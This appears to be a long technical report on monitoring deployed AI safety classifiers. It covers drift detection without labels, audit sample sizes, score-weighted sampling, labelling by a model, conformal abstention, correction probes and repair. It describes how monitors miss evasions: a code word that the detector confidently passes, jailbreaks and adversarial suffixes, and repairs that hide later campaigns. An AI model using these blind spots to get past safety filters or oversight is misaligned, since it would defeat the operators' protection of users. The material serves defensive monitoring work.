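When the code word lowers the flag rate to 1.8%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.78%. Multiplying that by the old miss rate gives about 8 missed messages a day, which is fewer than before, but the true number is 30. The method can't detect a fall in recall because it assumes recall is constant.

Garg and colleagues propose another approach, average thresholded confidence, which uses the classifier's confidence. The operator starts with labelled messages from before deployment. If the detector was wrong on 1.2% of them, the operator finds the confidence level below which 1.2% of them fall. The share of new messages below that level is the estimated error rate. This works if the relationship between errors and low confidence stays the same after the traffic changes.

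The detector is about 98% confident that the coded messages are harmless, so average thresholded confidence counts those predictions as correct, and the estimated error rate stays near 1.2% or falls slightly. The method is still good by the standards of the field. In tests on Civil Comments, its estimates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, while the other methods were off by 10.8 or more. An error of 7.1 points is much larger than the 0.2-point change in accuracy that the code word causes. A constant error would cancel out when comparing one week with the next, but the operator cannot check that it is constant. The estimates were also worse on image datasets with subtypes missing from the training data, a situation similar to a new kind of harm, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points.

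An operator can also train a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses this second model to estimate the error on each item, then tracks the share of items whose estimate is above a cut-off. The researchers choose the cut-off on labelled data so that the first model did well on at most 20% of the items above it. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that these wrongly selected items don't become more common after deployment. A new group of harmless users whose messages wrongly get high error estimates could break this assumption.

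Amoukou and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the error rate by counting only the errors that the second model selects. The calculation therefore leaves out harmful coded messages that the classifier missed if the second model can't distinguish them from ordinary conversation. The second model would also have few misses to learn from, since 10,000 labelled messages from the example service contain only ten.

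The method works in some settings. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of the shifts that increased a model's errors, while tracking the average estimated error detected 1%. Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so many of the shifts the method missed may not have mattered much. They tested it on tabular data and images, not on moderation text. Similarly, the error estimates that Sandoval and Topcu compute from a guard model's internal state are accurate only while the probe that produces them is calibrated to current traffic.

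*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, whereas most monitors start from the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data reject its hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is a sensible default for a safety system, because a small sample size alone can't produce false reassurance.

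The filter combines 12 measures of the classifier's confidence into an estimated probability that each decision is correct, then compares the average on new data with the average on old test data. Pouget and colleagues state that without good calibration on the new data, they can't guarantee a limit on how often the filter wrongly reports "suitable". They recommend periodically labelling a small sample of new data to correct the margin. In about 8,400 experiments on satellite images where accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points, the filter never approved the classifier.

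That margin is too wide for rare harm, since the example detector could miss every harmful message and lose only 0.9 points of accuracy. The filter would also miss the code word, because the detector is confident about the coded messages. Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift, applications where individual errors are critical, and users who try to manipulate the result, and moderation involves all three.

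These methods are still useful for errors where the detector is visibly uncertain, such as when it scores inputs on a new topic near its threshold. They can help an operator decide where to look first, but they can't show that nothing is wrong.

### DriftGuard on real comments

DriftGuard, the system built by Xin and colleagues, runs several monitors at once and updates the classifier if any of them exceeds its limit. These are its full results for the later Civil Comments data, including the score and text measurements already mentioned:

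| Measurement | Change | Limit | Alarm | Uses the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No | No |
| Average uncertainty | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No | No |
| Average score | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No | No |
| Flag rate | −0.0011 | Not stated | No | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +0.0325 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| Average rating for identity attacks | +0.0313 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
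| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +0.0123 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |

Xin and colleagues reasonably conclude that operators should monitor specific harms as well as overall text drift. The last column suggests a stronger conclusion, because only monitors that used labels raised alarms. The identity monitors relied on annotations supplied with the dataset, and the missed-harm monitor compared the classifier's decisions with the true labels. For live use, the researchers suggest using delayed human reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words instead, but they didn't test them.

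The increase in missed harm was modest. About half the test comments were toxic, and if the same was true of the reference sample, recall fell from about 87% to 84.5%. The hand-set limit of 0.005 was also tight. On a batch of 6,500 comments, chance alone would push the share of missed comments past it in about one of every 20 checks, even if the reference share were known exactly. The paper doesn't report recall separately for identity attacks, so it's unclear whether the increase in those attacks explains the extra misses.

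The label-free monitors did better on DynaHate, where average uncertainty rose by 0.22, seven times its limit. The classifier had low confidence on many of these comments, and confidence is informative in that situation.

After an alarm, DriftGuard trains the classifier on 800 recent comments. The targeted version aims for 280 toxic comments with low scores, 200 comments related to identity attacks, 200 harmless comments with high scores and 120 on which the classifier is most uncertain. The random version uses a random sample, balanced between toxic and harmless comments. Both versions need labels. The results are averages over three runs.

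| Test data | Update | Recall | Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Targeted | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Targeted | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

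Targeted updating gave higher recall and accuracy on both datasets, but random updating had the lower share of missed toxic comments among all comments. These results can't all be right. The missed share equals the toxic share multiplied by (1 − recall), and all three versions were tested on the same comments, so their figures should imply the same toxic share. On Civil Comments, the implied share is 50% for no update and targeted updating but 33% for random updating. On DynaHate, the shares are 55% and 43%. If the recall figures are correct, the missed share for random updating was about 7.5% on Civil Comments and 10.1% on DynaHate, higher than for targeted updating both times. Random updating's apparent advantage is probably a reporting error.

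The gain on DynaHate also came with more false alarms. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 63% of harmless comments before the targeted update and 71% after it. On Civil Comments, that share stayed near 21%, so the improvement there was more convincing.

### The price of an audit

An audit, unlike a replay set, measures the harm a classifier misses in current traffic. The operator draws a random sample of messages the classifier passed, and people label each one as harmful or harmless.

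On the example service, 10 of the 9,800 passed messages are normally harmful, or 0.102%. When recall falls to 70%, the figure is 30 of 9,820, or 0.305%. Call these shares p₀ and p₁. A standard approximation for the number of labels needed is

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change. The result is 2,366 labels.

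An exact calculation is better for such small counts. A sample of 2,500 passed messages contains an average of 2.6 misses when recall is 90% and 7.6 when it is 70%. If the operator raises an alarm at six or more misses, the chance of a false alarm is 4.5% and the chance of detecting the loss is 77%. To raise the chance of detection to 80% while keeping the chance of a false alarm at most 5%, the operator needs about 2,970 labels and an alarm at seven or more misses. At 30 seconds per message, reading them takes about 25 hours.

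This calculation assumes that the operator already knows the normal miss rate. If the operator instead compares an audit from before the change with one from after, each audit needs about 6,000 labels. Smaller changes also require more labels. A fall in recall from 90% to 80% only doubles the misses, and detecting it takes nearly 9,000 labels even when the normal rate is known. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, each of these samples would have to be roughly ten times larger.

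An operator can spread the labeling over time. At 360 labels a day, a sample of about 2,500 takes a week, and in that week the detector would miss about 140 more harmful messages than usual. With a weekly audit of that size, the six-miss rule would also give two or three false alarms a year.

### Choosing which messages to read

Most passed messages have very low scores and are harmless, so operators can save labels by concentrating on those with higher scores. Pinterest uses this approach to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that gives each item a weight:

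weight = number of views × (risk score + ε)

An item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The estimate divides each selected item's contribution by its chance of selection, so items unlikely to be selected count for more. This removes the bias towards high scores. The small constant ε, the floor, gives items with a score of zero some chance of selection. Without it, they would never be selected, and reweighting could not account for harm among them.

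The example service shows both the benefit and the weakness. Suppose an operator labels 500 passed messages a day, chosen in proportion to their scores, with no floor and no weighting by views. The scores of all passed messages add up to 630. A harmful message with a score of 0.5 is then about eight times as likely to be sampled as under simple random sampling, so ordinary near-misses are much easier to find.

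A coded message with a score of 0.02 is only a third as likely to enter the sample as before. With 20 coded messages a day, reviewers would find none in about three samples out of four. When they did find one, it would count as 63 messages in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but it is too low on most days and much too high on the rest. A floor of 0.05 roughly doubles the chance of finding a coded message and halves the size of the jumps in the estimate, but random sampling still finds more coded messages.

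Score-weighted sampling therefore works worst on the same errors as the label-free methods. An operator who uses it should reserve part of the budget for random sampling. A second detector can help choose the other messages to review. Leong added machine-generated text to prompts to make DeBERTa score them as safe, and Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past DeBERTa. Messages on which two detectors disagree are good candidates for review, but comparing detectors would not reveal a code word that both miss.

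### When a model does the labelling

Pinterest has a language model label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues say takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review and less than a tenth of the cost. At that price, thousands of labels a day are affordable. But the labelling model is itself a detector, with its own recall r and false-positive rate f, so the flag-rate equation applies to it too:

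measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

When harm is rare, the second term can dominate. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of its positive labels are mistakes. Suppose the example service uses such a model, with a recall of 90%, to audit its passed messages. When the detector's recall falls to 70%, the true share of misses triples, but the measured share only roughly doubles, from 0.19% to 0.37%. The measured share would rise about as much with no change in the detector if an update to the labelling model raised its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

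To guard against this, Dobi and colleagues keep comparing the model's labels with human ones. Before accepting a jump in the measured share as real, they have the model relabel the same items, and they send experts the positive items that most influence the estimate.

Human and model labels can also go into a single estimate, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Its basic form is

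estimate = model's rate on all items + (human rate − model's rate) on the items people labelled

Suppose the model marks 0.37% of all passed messages as harmful. People label 2,500 passed messages and find seven harmful ones (0.28%), while the model marks nine of the same messages (0.36%). The model overcounts by 0.08 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.37% − 0.08% = 0.29%. This correction removes the model's bias on average, so the method can limit false alarms without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. The paper contrasts this with monitors that use no labels, whose guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

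The reduction in human labels depends on how often the model and the human reviewers disagree. With the labelling model above, the earlier approximation gives about 1,740 human labels instead of 2,366, about a quarter fewer. The reduction is small because the model's false positives are about as common as the misses it is meant to find. To reduce the number much further, the operator would need a model with far fewer false positives, and confirming that it has fewer would take thousands of human labels.

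## What should be done after an alarm?

An alarm shows that a measurement has changed, and the right response depends on the cause. Restoring an earlier version of the detector helps if a bad update lowered its scores, but not if users have found a wording it misses. Operators should find the cause first, beginning with checks that need no new labels.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the example service flags 150 of its 10,000 messages one day instead of the usual 200, a z-score of −3.6. An engineer first checks whether the data are complete by looking at the number of messages, the share with missing or invalid scores, and any pile-up of scores at a default value. The engineer also compares the date of the change with the release log, which should cover the detector, the chatbot, the threshold, the length limits and the written policy. If neither check finds a problem, the engineer can rule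 out changes the operator made knowingly and faults that leave visible traces in the data. Leong advises treating an empty reply from a language-model judge as a failure rather than a safe verdict, which makes these faults easier to find.

The next step is to rescore the replay set. Different scores mean that the detector or its software has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update to a hosted service. Identical scores rule out such a change for the kinds of message in the set, so the engineer can then check whether the traffic has changed.

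The engineer then splits the traffic by language, product and customer. In this invented example, the service has a general chatbot and a coding assistant, and each of two different changes leads to 150 flags.

| | Usual day | More coding traffic | Fewer chatbot flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Chatbot flags | 180 (2.25%) | 90 (2.25%) | 130 (1.63%) |
| Coding messages | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
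| Coding flags | 20 (1%) | 60 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Total flags | 200 | 150 | 150 |

If growth in coding traffic explains the whole drop, both products still have their usual flag rates. A loss of protection is then less likely, but the detector may always have been weaker on code, and if so, the service now misses a larger share of harm. If the chatbot's flag rate has fallen instead, its z-score is −3.8 and the engineer can ignore the coding assistant. An engineer who compares 50 groups should use the wider limit of about four standard errors.

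Finally, people read samples of the flagged and passed messages. On a normal day, the detector flags 90 harmful messages and misses 10. These three results all fit a total of 150 flags:

| Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages passed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | The harmless traffic has changed, and recall is still 90% |
| 40 | 4 | People are sending fewer harmful messages, and recall is still about 90% |
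| 40 | 60 | Recall has fallen to 40% |

Reviewers can read all 150 flagged messages in 75 minutes, at 30 seconds each, and that is enough to separate the first explanation from the other two. To distinguish a day with fewer harmful messages from a loss of recall, they must also audit messages the classifier passed.

Splitting the traffic first can greatly reduce the number of labels that audit needs. In the code-word example, finding the extra misses took about 2,970 labels across the whole service. If all 20 coded messages a day arrive through one product that handles 1,000 messages a day, misses there rise from about 0.1% to 2% of passed messages, and about 150 labels are enough to detect the rise just as reliably.

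Dolin and colleagues propose a slightly different order for medical models. They test for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance, and only then look for the affected subgroup and use its labels to recalibrate the model. This order suits medicine, where outcomes eventually provide labels. For a safety classifier, it makes more sense to look for the subgroup first, although Dolin and colleagues consider it an open problem to find the subgroup reliably.

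### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | When it suits | New labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores have shifted but kept their order | Few or none, with stored prompts | Doesn't catch confident misses |
| Send uncertain messages to people | Many scores fall near the threshold | None at first | Takes reviewers' time, and confident misses still pass |
| Refit a correction layer | The detector's internal state still separates the new harm | Hundreds | Needs access to that internal state |
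| Retrain the detector | A new kind of harm or a new policy | Hundreds or more | Can flag more harmless messages |
| Roll back | A faulty update | None | Doesn't help if the traffic has changed |

Moving the threshold is the quickest of these responses. If an update lowers every score by 0.1, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 restores the original decisions. The operator can choose the new threshold by rescoring stored harmless prompts, then check recall on stored harmful ones.

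Lowering the threshold is a poor response to new wording. On the example service, a threshold of 0.30 would raise the number of flags from 200 to 600 a day and still miss coded messages that score 0.02. Even a threshold of 0.05, which would flag 36% of all traffic, would miss them.

Instead of flagging the extra 400 messages, the operator could have the detector abstain on them and leave the decision to a person. Reviewing them would take a little over three hours a day. Coded messages would still pass unreviewed.

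### Choosing when to abstain

Conformal prediction uses labelled data to set the range of abstention. It gives each message a set of plausible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability (90% in Leong's experiment). Coverage is the share of messages whose set contains the true label. The guarantee holds if old and new messages are exchangeable, as when both are random draws from the same traffic.

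The operator gives each labelled calibration message a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the probability that the detector assigned to its true label. With 300 calibration messages, the limit q is the 271st smallest value. The label set for a new message includes every label whose strangeness is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.25. A message with a harm score of 0.83 gets the set {harmful}, because that label has a strangeness of 0.17, which is below q. A message with a score of 0.50 gets an empty set, because both labels have a strangeness of 0.50, which is above q. If q were 0.60, the same message would get both labels. The detector abstains in either case, because the set doesn't contain exactly one label. The coded message with a score of 0.02 gets {harmless} and passes.

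The coverage guarantee is weaker than it may sound for rare harm because it applies to traffic as a whole. When 1% of messages are harmful, coverage could be 90% even if every harmful message got a set that left out the correct label.

When traffic changes, the messages are no longer exchangeable and coverage can fall. A standard correction gives more weight to calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. Ideally, each weight is

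w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, and kept them between 0.1 and 10. He used paraphrased harmful prompts, public jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial suffixes as the new traffic.

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated old messages from new ones perfectly, so every calibration message looked unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights don't show which old messages are relevant, and the software gave no warning that this had happened.

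Equal weights can still raise coverage a little because the formula gives the new message a weight of 1. With 300 calibration messages weighted 0.1 each, the total weight is 300 × 0.1 + 1 = 31. Reaching 90% of that takes 279 calibration messages instead of 271, so q rises slightly whatever the new traffic looks like.

The correction raised DeBERTa's coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, but it added at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three classifiers, whose coverage stayed below 40%. DeBERTa gained only two points on the adversarial suffixes designed to fool it.

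### What 32 dimensions restored

Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. With so many dimensions and only a few hundred messages, a regression can separate even groups that don't differ. Leong showed this by randomly splitting Text-Moderation's harmless embeddings into two groups. The regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did little better than chance on other data.

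Leong then reduced each embedding to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both classifiers collapsed. Leong did not measure whether the reduction also restores coverage on the other two kinds of new traffic.

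These gains are hard to interpret because all the calibration messages were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful. Reweighting harmless messages can't show how a detector scores harmful ones, so the experiment doesn't test the correction in the situation it was designed for.

Coverage can also rise just because the sets get larger. A harmful message's set contains the right label if its score is at least 1 − q, so raising q lets more harmful messages qualify. Once q exceeds 0.5, messages with middling scores get both labels and go to a reviewer. A system that gave every message both labels would have 100% coverage but send all traffic to reviewers. Leong did not measure set sizes or the share of abstentions, so we don't know how much review the restored coverage would require.

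### A layer that corrects verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification leaves the detector unchanged and adds two small probes that read its internal state. One probe estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be correct, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimate is below 50%, the method reverses the verdict.

The two kinds of verdict have separate probes because they fail in opposite ways. A "safe" verdict can only be wrong by letting harm through, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. Suppose that at a certain probe score, "safe" verdicts are correct 90% of the time and "unsafe" ones 50%, and three-quarters of the verdicts are "safe". A single calibration for both would return

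0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

which is far too high for the "unsafe" verdicts. In practice the gain came from giving the probes separate weights, and separate calibration added almost nothing. Separate probes beat a single shared one in all 60 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points depending on the detector and dataset.

The table shows how the corrections affected three safety classifiers, Llama Guard, WildGuard and Beaver. Agreement means agreement with GPT-5-Nano, the language model that applied the operator's policy.

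| Dataset and detector | Agreement, before → after | Missed harm caught | Harmless items blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
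| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The layer can catch confident misses, which moving the threshold can't. Sandoval and Topcu's probes caught 70% of Llama Guard's misses on PKU-SafeRLHF when given its internal state, but only 22% when given just its score. Customers of a hosted classifier that returns only a score would therefore lose most of the benefit.

False flags could increase substantially on ordinary traffic. If the rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%, the example service would block about 300 more harmless messages every day. The gains also depend on trusting the judge, whose labels trained the probes. Agreement with human labels fell in two of the six combinations, with the largest drop, from 98.7% to 95.7%, for WildGuard on WildGuardMix.

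### Detecting simulated campaigns

The probes also supply a drift signal. For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts the items whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50%, and separately those below 95%. It accumulates evidence that these counts are rising, much as a CUSUM does.

Sandoval and Topcu tested it on Llama Guard with simulated campaigns, each from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. After 2,000 clean items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran ten simulations for each of ten categories and compared the monitor with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on Llama Guard's scores.

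| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median campaign share at the alarm | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts from the probes | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

A share of 11.5% corresponds to about 7,300 items after the campaign began, about 420 of them from the campaign. The KS test took about 1,200 items longer than the event counts, or three hours on the example service. But it raised no false alarms, while the event counts would raise one about every 12 days on that service. All 90 clean runs drew on the same stream, so both false-alarm rates are uncertain.

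The two monitors had the same false-alarm allowance, but the KS test raised no false alarms in these runs. A lower KS threshold might have closed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that event counts detect drift better. A monitor based on average thresholded confidence raised false alarms in all 90 clean runs, because low-confidence items were slightly more common in the clean traffic than in its calibration data.

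Event counts are more useful for diagnosis because they show the direction of the errors, whereas a KS test on scores only shows that the distribution has changed. All 100 alarms came from "safe" verdicts, which correctly pointed to missed harm. Sandoval and Topcu also built two campaigns from harmless items that Llama Guard blocks, and all 20 alarms in those campaigns came from "unsafe" verdicts.

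### How much did the repairs improve?

In a separate run of 100 episodes, each alarm triggered an audit. Sandoval and Topcu refitted the probes with 300 newly labelled items and tested them on another 300. They accepted the repair if, compared with levels before the drift, recall had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked had risen by no more than five. If the repair failed, they added another 300 labels, up to four rounds in all.

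By this standard they repaired 79 episodes, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600, and the maximum was 1,500. With all the labels available from the dataset, 87 episodes passed.

Many of these repairs changed little. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median change was 1.4 points, and each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points. In the 35 episodes without a gain, the old probes did at least as well on the same test items, so they would have met the recall requirement without repair. The figure of 79 therefore counts every episode that ended within the tolerance, whether or not the repair was the reason.

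A service where harm is rare would also probably need more labels. One of the 300-item tests contained 47 unsafe items. A random sample of 300 messages from the example service would contain about three, too few to measure recall, and finding 47 would require labeling about 4,700 messages.

### Retraining and rolling back

Sandoval and Topcu treat fine-tuning as a last resort. They tried it on one episode, a disinformation campaign on which the probes had failed even with 3,720 labels. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on 480 labelled items, which took about six minutes on one GPU, and repeated this with five random seeds. The results below come from a larger test of 2,820 items. To pass, a system needed a recall of at least 76.1% and could block at most 6.9% of harmless items.

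| System | Recall | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 76.4% | 4.7% |
| Original detector with refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned detector | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% |
| Fine-tuned detector with refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning raised recall, but in four of the five runs it blocked too many harmless items. Refitting the probes afterwards fixed that but lost some of the recall. However, the original detector also passed this larger test, with or without probes. The failure that led to the fine-tuning came from a test of only 300 items, which is too small to measure recall precisely. In a later test of the same size, with 47 unsafe items, one item changed recall by two points. Sandoval and Topcu accept that the experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning was necessary.

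Retraining makes most sense when an audit has found a kind of harm that the detector misses and simpler remedies can't catch. For example, DriftGuard's targeted update raised recall on later comments by about three points. Self-training requires fewer labels, but Piet and colleagues found that it works well only if the detector's early labels are accurate. With either method, the operator should test the new version on the replay set and choose its threshold again before release.

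Rolling back is the best first response when the replay set shows that an update damaged the detector. This requires the operator to have kept the old version with its threshold and surrounding software. A probe has to match the chatbot it reads, so an operator who restores the old chatbot must also restore its probe. Customers of a service like Perspective API, which didn't offer old versions, can't roll back. The repair experiments described here all changed the traffic, not the software, so they provide no evidence on how well rollback works.

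### When repairs hide the next campaign

After a repair, the operator must decide what now counts as normal. Sandoval and Topcu added each repaired campaign to the reference traffic, at the share it had reached when the alarm went off, and then started another campaign from a different category. They ran five such chains, which reached 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 successful repairs.

Three chains ended when a repair failed. The other two ended with campaigns, one of fraud and one of material harm, that never raised an alarm. The monitor had detected both categories every time in clean traffic. But when these two campaigns arrived, campaign items already made up 54% of the reference in one chain and 43% in the other, so more of them hardly changed the counts.

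The probes may have learned to handle the new campaign, or the monitor may have stopped detecting harm that still got through. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show which had happened. Operators can avoid this dependence on alarms by auditing a random sample on a fixed schedule. They can also keep comparing traffic with the original reference as well as the updated one, which would at least show how far the traffic has moved since the start.

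### Who has to monitor after release?

European law requires providers of some AI systems to monitor them after release, and American researchers and officials have published recommendations and lists of problems. The texts discussed here don't set a monitoring procedure specifically for safety filters.

The EU AI Act's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act's *Chapter IX* adds that monitoring should follow a written plan and identify any need for immediate corrective action. A safety filter inside a high-risk system would affect that system's performance, so the provider would have good reason to include the filter in the plan. *Article 72* doesn't prescribe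 a statistic, a limit on false alarms or a minimum recall.

It is less clear whether a filter could be high-risk in its own right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety. The literal wording could cover a filter that blocks instructions for making poison. But the rule that uses this definition concerns products under EU product legislation, so a filter on a general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside it.

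The amendment also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists August 2, 2026 as the date when the monitoring duty began to apply to some product-related systems. This is hard to reconcile with the postponement, so providers of those systems should check the amended law.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. It imposes no duties, but it describes a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and uncertainty about what to measure. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and an operator who wants such a plan for a safety filter currently has to write one.

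Dolin and colleagues argue that medical AI needs tests with stated error rates instead of occasional manual checks. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They also warn that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients, just as a service-wide flag rate can hide a failure in one language. Their proposal covers predictive medical models and excludes large language models. The argument also applies to safety classifiers, although their operators can't get labels by waiting for outcomes, as hospitals often can.
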